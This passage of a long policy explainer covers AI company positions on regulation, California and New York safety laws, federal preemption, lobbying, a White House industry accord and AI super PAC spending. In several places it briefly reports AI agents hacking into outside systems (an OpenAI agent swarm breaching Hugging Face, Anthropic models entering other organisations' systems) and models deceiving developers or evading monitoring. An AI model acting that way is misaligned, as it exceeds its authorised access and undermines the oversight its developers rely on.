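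*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) proposes strict liability enforcement instead. Karpf argues that companies would slow themselves down if they had to pay heavily when their models hacked somebody. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, also wants to hold AI companies liable for unsafe products, and Sacks, an unusual ally for her, publicly agreed. Constantin notes that the European Union is moving the same way, and its strict product liability rules will cover software from 9 December.

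Liability works well when a company can afford to pay for the harm it causes. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. If an AI-assisted pandemic killed a million people and courts valued each death at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion, about ten times Anthropic's valuation. A company can't lose more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit would do too little to deter it from taking a small risk of a disaster on this scale. Nobody could sue after human extinction. Liability is therefore a strong alternative to licensing for harms like hacked websites, but a weak one for the catastrophes that Amodei worries about most.

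### A test for both sides

One way to judge whether a company means what it says is to check whether it has backed policies that cost it money, or dropped commitments that got in its way. This evidence can mislead, because an apparent sacrifice may be meant to improve the company's reputation, and people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Critics of regulation should face the same test as its supporters.

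#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's clearest sacrifice came from a dispute over military contracts. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use" of Claude, and Anthropic wanted assurances that this would not include autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Platformer, the phrase worried Anthropic because no statute deals with autonomous weapons and no regulation sets standards for AI-assisted surveillance, so "lawful" ruled out very little.

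Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, then said he was declaring the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a leaked memo in which Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater" and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies". Anthropic still did military work. At the time, American forces were using Claude in Iran as part of a system that helps select targets.

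Courts have ruled differently on two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the other. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that both rulings can stand because the designations rest on different laws. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

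The refusal did not cripple Anthropic. Goldman reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $19 billion by early March, up 36% in two weeks. Strong demand for coding tools explains much of that, so the growth doesn't show that defying the Pentagon was good publicity. But Anthropic couldn't have known how much the refusal would hurt it, and it accepted a serious risk.

The episode also fits badly with a plan to capture the federal government, because a company with such a plan would presumably try to stay on good terms with federal officials. Amodei has since proposed giving the same government the power to block Anthropic's models and even its training runs. He may hope for a friendlier administration, but he can't choose who will use that power.

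#### Anthropic's loosened pledge

The best evidence against Anthropic is a policy change from the same weeks. In February it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the pledge that governs how it develops dangerous models. Goldman explains that Anthropic would no longer unilaterally hold back a new model just because it didn't yet know how to make it safe.

A promise to stop is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, and Anthropic removed its promise for that situation. It argues that pausing alone would merely put another company in front. That may well be right, but Anthropic could have made the same argument when it first adopted the policy. With the six-week training delay in November, it moved partway back towards its old position. But that delay was fixed and Anthropic chose its length, whereas the old promise could have stopped the company for as long as the safety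 problem lasted.

Anthropic was also hesitant about SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required the largest developers to document and review the safety of a narrow class of models. It opposed the bill at first, but after amendments Amodei told the governor that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". The governor vetoed the bill. A year later, Anthropic supported SB 53, which added little to its compliance costs, though its support helped provoke Sacks's attack.

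#### The stock market listing

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, between Amodei's two essays on slowing down. Karpf had already complained that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He noted that the company was boasting of a possible $30 trillion market.

ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) describes how the warnings could help the companies present themselves as careful market leaders just when they need new investors, and divert attention from existing problems. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complains that talk of existential risk has crowded out discussion of military uses of AI, which are already killing people. Anthropic replied that it has been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent training pause.

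The listing gives Anthropic mixed incentives. A reputation for caution may attract customers and some investors, but requesting a law that lets the government block its next product could make its shares less attractive. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) reports that the co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and that a company they own will hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The pledge weakens the idea that they are doing this for personal wealth. It doesn't address the worry that they want power, which the voting arrangement strengthens.

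#### OpenAI

OpenAI's support for regulation has changed much more than Anthropic's. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that regulation was "essential". The AI Now Institute points out that fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047. OpenAI also removed explicit bans on military uses from its policies in 2024. Jan Leike, who had led its work on aligning superintelligence, left for Anthropic that year and wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". When California passed SB 53 in 2025, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

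Altman then moved back towards regulation in 2026. In July he was open to mandatory tests before release but said the "right version matters a lot", according to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*. By September OpenAI supported mandatory national safety requirements.

The AI Now Institute thinks the industry's early support for guardrails was superficial and disappeared once political power shifted towards deregulation. That explains 2024 and 2025 better than 2026, when Altman was asking for rules while President Trump was calling the risks a "HOAX". Altman might have been following public opinion instead, or protecting OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, or responding to what the incident showed. OpenAI did delay its own work after the incident, pausing some training for two weeks and keeping some of its largest training runs on hold for longer while it added security controls.

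#### Meta, Nvidia and the investors

Meta and Nvidia seem to have taken few positions in this dispute that would do much harm to their own businesses. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so free models hurt companies that sell access to AI more than they hurt Meta. Zuckerberg supports export controls on chips, but they mostly burden Meta's Chinese rivals and Nvidia. Nvidia profits when more people run models on their own hardware, and it would probably sell fewer chips if laboratories slowed down or the government tightened export controls. Huang's opposition to new laws and his open-weights letter fit Nvidia's interests.

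Zuckerberg also helped to stop a very mild measure. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order that would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg led a last-minute push against it, while Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. A company that declined to take part might have looked careless, however, and voluntary schemes can become compulsory.

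Sacks is a venture capitalist, and startup investors generally benefit from light regulation and cheap open models. His support for product liability counts in his favour, since liability could be expensive for startups too.

None of this shows that Zuckerberg or Huang is insincere. They may believe openness is best, even though their companies profit from it. But their beliefs have never required them to give up enough for outsiders to judge how firmly they hold them. Anthropic has kept some expensive commitments and broken others, and that record is better evidence of conviction than anything Meta or Nvidia has offered.

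### Motive and merit

A company's motives don't determine whether its proposal is good. OpenAI may gain from talking about its agents breaking into Hugging Face, but the break-in still happened. A test that catches a model capable of designing a pathogen is useful even if the person who suggested it wanted to hurt a competitor. Sincere people can also unknowingly write rules that protect incumbents.

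Motives matter more when outsiders can't check the evidence, as with the parts of METR's assessment that Anthropic redacted, because readers have to decide how far to trust a company that gains from looking both powerful and responsible. Anthropic's motives hardly matter for public evidence, such as a published experiment that other researchers can repeat.

Belief and profit can also coincide without either one causing the other. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described such cases as alliances of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it removed their legal competitors. A single company can have both motives. Anthropic's founders already feared AI when they started the company. They then built expensive safety teams, so a law that requires such teams now costs Anthropic less than it costs other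 companies.

Amodei writes that he got involved in work on AI's risks as early as 2016, when he had no company to protect. This is good evidence that he didn't invent the danger to sell Claude. It is weaker evidence that self-interest plays no part in his support for any particular rule now, because people easily believe that what suits them is best for everyone.

Kahn answers Sacks differently, by comparing AI to restaurants. Large chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. Safety may therefore justify giving large firms some advantage. But the comparison somewhat understates the risk to competition, since a restaurant is far easier to start than an AI company that needs billions of dollars of computing. AI also has far fewer competitors, so a rule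 that removed even one would matter much more.

### Checking the proposals

The wording of a rule is better evidence of regulatory capture than its author's character. The table lists features of a rule that would help incumbents and compares them with what the companies have proposed.

| Feature | Sign of capture | What the companies propose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size threshold | Small developers have the same duties as large ones | Amodei would cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power |
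| Choice of evaluators | Companies choose their own | Amodei wants government agencies or testers they license; at present Anthropic and OpenAI choose |
| Payment | Evaluators depend on the companies they judge | Hassabis wants the industry to fund the testing body |
| Open weights | A ban, or a standard only closed models can meet | Amodei opposes a blanket ban but wants mandatory tests |
| Liability | Official approval protects a company from lawsuits | Amodei would keep companies liable for carelessness |
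| Coordination | Competitors agree privately on how fast to move | Amodei wants an antitrust waiver, with the government involved |

The size threshold is the strongest answer to the charge that Amodei wants to crush startups, because few startups train models that large. The threshold matters more to a company trying to catch up, because the duties begin just as it becomes a serious competitor. A $10 million audit adds only 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, so a long wait for approval would probably hurt such a company more than the cost of the audit. Legislators would also have to keep raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper, or the law would gradually reach much smaller companies. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years.

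The AI Now Institute criticised SB 813, a 2025 California bill that would have let AI companies certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate to protect themselves in court. Amodei's November plan contains no such protection, so Sacks's September complaint about an approval process that replaces liability doesn't apply to it.

The evaluators' independence is a weaker point. Sacks calls METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and Karpf quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. AI safety is a small field, so some personal connections are inevitable. A law could reduce the problem by having a public agency assign the evaluators, pay them from a levy on all frontier companies, and make them wait before taking a job at a company they had examined. The companies would still provide the money,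 but none of them could punish a critical evaluator by withholding it. Hassabis's industry-funded body could work this way, but it could repeat the mistake Gomez describes if companies can choose who examines them.

Open weights are harder to judge, because the same rule could be good safety policy and very profitable for Anthropic. Nobody can recall published weights, so there is good reason to test an open model more strictly before release. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models while dealing with their particular risks. Whether a law does this would depend on the standard it sets. A law that required developers to monitor every user or withdraw a faulty model would effectively ban open models. An open developer could at least try to meet a requirement to show that people couldn't easily retrain the model to help make a biological weapon.

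A limit on the speed of progress could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on how it was designed. If a law capped how capable the best model could be at any given time, the leading company would have to wait while the others caught up. Karpf describes Anthropic as currently winning the race, so this would be a real sacrifice. If the law instead capped how much each company could improve in a year, everyone would keep their place and Anthropic would stay ahead.

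## How has the split shaped lobbying over AI laws?

AI companies and their investors have weakened the main state safety laws but haven't eliminated them. Bills in California and New York would have forbidden developers to release unreasonably dangerous models, but the laws that passed mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Opponents also asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI at all, but the Senate refused in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. President Trump has since pursued the same goal, while collecting safety promises from AI companies, though these promises have no legal force of their own.

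### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its co-sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction. The final text covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The computing threshold came from a 2023 order by President Biden, which made developers report models of that size to the federal government. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

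The developer of such a model would have had to:

- protect it from theft and be able to shut it down completely;
- write, publish and follow a safety protocol;
- test whether the model could cause or help to cause a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent one;
- keep the model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
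- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by a model acting with little supervision also counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

American negligence law ordinarily requires reasonable care, so a careless developer could already lose a lawsuit. SB 1047 would have added a list of precautions and let a public official sue for penalties or ask a court to stop a dangerous release before anyone was hurt.

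### How the industry fought it

OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator all opposed the bill. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the federal government should handle the safety of frontier models, and that a California law could drive engineers and companies out of the state. Developers of open models worried that they might be liable for changes other people made to their models. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill.

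Hinton, Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies supported the bill. The employees' letter put some of them at odds with their own management, as the petition on pacing did at Meta two years later.

Anthropic tried to change the bill. In July 2024 it offered support if the legislature removed a planned state regulator for frontier models and stopped the state from punishing developers before any harm had occurred. Its argument was that nobody yet knew the best precautions, so companies should choose their own and answer for the results. In August the legislature made most of the changes Anthropic wanted:

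- It dropped the new regulator, leaving a small board to set thresholds and issue guidance.
- Developers no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.
- They had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, where an earlier draft had demanded "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe.
- The attorney general could seek penalties only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
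- Anyone who modified a covered model became responsible for it as a developer only after spending more than $10 million on the modification.

These changes addressed some of the best objections, particularly the one about small companies that build on other people's models. They persuaded Anthropic that the bill was probably worth having, though the company never quite endorsed it. OpenAI still opposed the bill in a letter sent six days after the amendments.

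Companies had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, and he did so on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", since a small model used for something dangerous might do more harm. Taken literally, this is an argument for a broader law, which most of the bill's opponents would have disliked even more. Newsom had heard from powerful people on both sides, and his letter doesn't show how much the lobbying mattered.

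### From safeguards to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. The next month Wiener rewrote SB 53, a narrower bill than SB 1047, along these lines, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

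| | SB 1047 (final text, vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
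| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but the developer must publish a report before release |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | None, but the developer must disclose how it uses outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
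| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum penalty under SB 1047 would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million, about as much revenue as Anthropic was making every eight minutes in August 2026.

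SB 53 became milder as it moved through the legislature. Wiener's July version required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed them in September. It also added the revenue threshold, which protects startups but means that a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train an extremely powerful model and have only the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer.

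Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a testing agreement with the federal government. Trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz continued to argue that states should leave frontier AI to Congress. The opposition was much quieter than in 2024, presumably because the bill required much less. The largest laboratories already published most of what it required.

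SB 53 mainly holds AI companies to their own promises. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. But the developer decides what goes in the framework and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would therefore do little to prevent a change like the one Anthropic made in February 2026, when it gave up its pledge to hold back models that it didn't know how to make safe.

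The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and the OpenAI–Hugging Face attack caused neither. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether OpenAI's swarm met that description.

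Disclosure still has some value because it helps outsiders find out what a company is doing, even if it doesn't let them stop it. SB 53 makes large developers send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which the public might never hear about otherwise. It also forbids false statements about these risks and protects employees who report them.

Lobbying was only one reason for the change from safeguards to disclosure. Amodei thought then that strict rules would be premature, and the governor's experts also emphasised transparency. Someone who agreed with them could have preferred SB 53 on its merits. By 2026 Amodei no longer thought strict rules were premature, and his November plan would restore outside testing and the power to block a release, both of which California had dropped or rejected.

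### The same change in New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. A super PAC financed by AI investors later targeted the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the State Assembly. Before the bill passed, its sponsors removed a requirement for annual audits but kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because of that ban, the bill that reached Governor Kathy Hochul was in some ways closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53.

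New York governors often sign a bill only after the legislature has agreed to amend it. After months of lobbying by technology companies and investors, Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of the bill with the text of California's law. She and the sponsors agreed on a compromise in December 2025, and she signed the act on that basis.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed at signing |
| --- | --- | --- |
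| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but the developer must publish its safety framework |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
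| Oversight | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division receive safety protocols | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result but asked for a federal law. The sponsors kept the short deadline for reports and gained a specialist office, which California lacks, but they lost the ban on release and the maximum penalty fell by 90%.

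In Illinois, OpenAI supported a liability bill, SB 3444, in April 2026, and Anthropic opposed it. Under the bill, a developer that published safety reports would not be liable for a critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. California's legislators had settled for disclosure when they couldn't get safeguards. The Illinois bill would have gone further by shielding developers that disclosed their plans from lawsuits over such harms when they resulted from ordinary carelessness.

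### The attempts to stop the states

Opponents of state AI laws had good reason to prefer lobbying Congress to lobbying fifty state legislatures. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed giving companies relief from state AI rules in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a much blunter measure, a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models or automated decisions. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace them.

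That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Amodei called it "far too blunt" in a newspaper essay and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. Many state officials of both parties also objected, including 17 Republican governors.

The Senate's rules for budget bills require every provision to affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter, tied it to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee who wanted to protect children and musicians from AI, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions for both. She then decided that the exemptions were too weak and moved to strike the ban entirely. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to do so. Fewer senators opposed the ban than that vote suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted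 to strike it once they saw that they would lose.

The White House kept trying to curb state AI laws. Its July 2025 plan for AI proposed considering a state's regulatory climate when deciding on federal funding, according to the policy database AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*. Supporters of preemption in Congress tried to add it to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's purpose as protecting innovation from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

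A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump's order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and states on the list could lose part of their federal broadband money. The agencies that regulate communications and trade had to consider whether their existing powers could override state rules. The order also asked Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would leave some subjects, including child safety, to the states.

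A 2023 Supreme Court ruling was an obstacle to the lawsuits. One argument in Trump's order was that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce in other states. But the Court had upheld a California law on pork that affected farmers all over the country, so a state law isn't invalid merely because companies elsewhere have to change what they do. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order.

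### Why preemption became the main battleground

An AI company usually sells the same model everywhere, so one large state can set rules for the country. When a developer publishes a safety framework to satisfy California, people in Texas can read it too. Congress has passed no comparable law, so the decision on whether states may legislate also determines, for now, whether frontier models face any binding safety rules.

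The companies' complaint about a patchwork of state laws is partly fair. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, on subjects from hiring to chatbots, and even a mild law costs money to understand. But the complaint is weak when applied to frontier safety laws, because New York largely copied California's. For example, the two states' deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a company can meet both by reporting every incident within 72 hours and emergencies within 24.

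Almost everyone in the dispute says they want a national standard. In December 2025 Huang said that federal regulation would be wisest and that state-by-state rules would bring the industry to a halt. In September 2026 he said that no new laws were needed. These remarks are compatible if he mainly wants a national standard to put an end to state rules. But Amodei wants one that gives an agency the power to block a model.

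A federal law has to settle two separate matters, namely how strict its own rules are and whether states may add to them.

| | States may go further | States may not go further |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict federal rules | Amodei's plan, in most areas | One demanding rulebook for the whole country |
| Few or no federal rules | The situation in 2026 | The proposed moratorium; the White House's legislative framework |

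The White House's 2026 framework for AI legislation would override state AI laws without creating any new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. OpenAI's September proposals, which combine federal requirements with support for state safety laws, are closer to Amodei's plan than the framework is.

The top right cell offers a possible compromise in which companies would get uniformity and advocates of guardrails would get strict rules. While states can legislate, companies have a reason to accept federal rules in exchange for uniformity. If Congress overrode state laws first and promised to write the rules later, companies would already have uniformity and could oppose every draft. Advocates of guardrails therefore refuse to give up state laws in return for a promise of federal rules.

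Opponents of regulation, by contrast, worry that if a federal law sets only a minimum standard, they could accept strict national rules and still face stricter ones in California a year later.

A ceiling also fixes the rules when Congress passes it, even though AI changes quickly. The original moratorium, had the Senate kept it, would have restricted state AI laws until 2035. The Hugging Face incident happened barely a year after the vote. A federal ceiling would be less dangerous if it expired after two or three years, or if an agency could tighten the rules without a new act of Congress, but the White House framework rules out a new agency.

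### What the companies spend in Washington

Companies must report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. The approximate totals, in millions of dollars, were:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 24.4 | 26.3 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| Anthropic | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Meta spent more than twice as much in 2025 as the other three together, but its total is a poor measure of its interest in frontier safety. The totals cover every subject on which a company lobbies, and Meta also has to worry about privacy, children's use of social media, competition law and tax. Nvidia probably spent much of its increase on lobbying over chip exports. It fought a bill by Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China.

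Anthropic's spending on federal lobbying rose more than fourfold in a year and slightly overtook OpenAI's, so the advocates of guardrails now have a serious lobbying operation in Washington. The federal figures leave out donations to super PACs and lobbying in California and New York, where the companies fought over SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

### Washington turns to frontier models

Until 2026 the administration mostly treated safety rules as an obstacle. In its June fact sheet, it still called Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". But the fact sheet describes an order, which Trump signed on 2 June, that set up reviews of frontier models. The administration had shown little interest in such reviews before Anthropic's Mythos model demonstrated what AI could do in a cyberattack.

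The companies had already fought over an earlier version, which Trump abandoned in May. The June order created no licensing system, so it fell far short of the agency Amodei proposed that month.

Banks returned to the subject with Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, in a bill that would let AI laboratories share safety information without antitrust liability. A 2015 law already gives companies a similar exemption when they exchange information about cyberattacks. If one laboratory finds that its agents have learned to evade a common kind of monitoring, its competitors ought to know quickly, without waiting for lawyers to decide whether sharing the finding is legal.

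The proposal is much narrower than the waiver Amodei wants. Companies that share information about a fault can still release whatever they like, whereas competitors that agree on a slower pace jointly hold back their products. Sacks's complaint about a cartel applies to agreements on pace but hardly at all to sharing information about faults. Companies could still misuse a safety exchange to learn one another's release dates or prices, so the exemption would need clear limits.

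### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House and signed an accord with six of them. On the same day he ordered the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The Accord's name is therefore misleading. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the Accord is about AI in general, not machines that far exceed people.

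The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The text takes up one page, with the signatures on another. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes it at length, gives its starting point as the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Companies that train and deploy frontier models should then set up four layers of checks:

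1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
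4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The clause on hacking clearly responds to real incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that three of the signatories had recently disclosed such incidents, including four cases in which Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems.

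The Accord is not legally binding, and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the companies commit to the steps either way. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them.

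The signatories could agree on the Accord's text because it left their main dispute open. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (IANS, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg also called it "a start" that the whole industry could accept. But Amodei wanted it to lead to a law, and Zuckerberg had refused a coordinated slowdown earlier that month. Huang could sign without changing his view that each company should pace itself, since the Accord's four layers describe how a company checks its own work.

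The layer on outside assessment is the most substantial concession, because California and New York had both dropped mandatory audits from their bills. Amodei says the Accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators, which seems generous. An embedded evaluator has access like an employee's, whereas a company could satisfy the Accord's wording with an auditor who visits once a year and sees only what the company chooses to show. The four layers don't require the company to publish the auditor's findings or to hold back a model that does badly.

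Critics focused on this freedom. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter standards for auditors, but the question is a good one, because if any firm can call itself an independent evaluator, a company can choose a lenient one. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the Accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

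The administration has also taken a role alongside the companies. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees frontier AI largely as a matter of national security, though a task force can't give itself the power to license models.

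State law could make parts of the Accord enforceable. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the safety framework it has published. If OpenAI or Meta wrote the four layers into its framework and then ignored them, California's attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The federal preemption the White House wants would probably remove this power. The companies' promises to Trump would then be voluntary unless Congress wrote them into the same law.

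## What did the rival super PACs spend, and what did they achieve?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on the 2026 congressional elections, but it is hard to find a race they clearly changed. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one set of national rules, while its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. They fought hardest over a Democratic primary in Manhattan, which was won by a candidate who was not part of their dispute and who also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future lost the general election race it had spent the most on.

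### Who pays for the two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's campaign finance database, lists four super PACs in the network. The lead committee collects most of the money and passes it to Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. The fourth, Building the Future, began running ads for supporters of data centres in October 2026. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

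Four people gave almost all of the money the super PACs have disclosed. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale's company gave $250,000, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

The Brockmans gave their own money to Leading the Future, and OpenAI is not among the donors the super PACs have disclosed, though journalists often describe the group as OpenAI's side of a war with Anthropic. Databases that group donations by employer add to the confusion. The distinction between OpenAI's money and its president's is small, but it helps explain how OpenAI could ask for mandatory safety rules in September while Brockman's money supported candidates who preferred lighter ones.

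The other network centres on Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs, as Axios explains in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and the Public First PAC is bipartisan. Some reports wrongly call Public First Action itself a super PAC. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it.

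Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says the organisation may use the money only for public education and policy work, and not to influence any election. Bloomberg Government's headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), is therefore misleading. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

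Anthropic's condition is weaker than it sounds, because if Anthropic pays for the public education, Public First Action can save other donors' money for elections. Outsiders can't tell how much this happens, because the nonprofit doesn't publish its donors either. Carson told CNBC that the donors include employees of OpenAI, Google and X.

Several smaller groups also took part, including the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, and the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that supported Republican Senate candidates. Meta has its own committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned database, lists one for state races in Texas, another in Illinois, and a dormant one with $45 million. The $79 million covers only House and Senate seats, so it excludes whatever Meta spent on state legislators.

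### Why the totals disagree

Leading the Future's announcements and its filings with the Federal Election Commission give very different totals.

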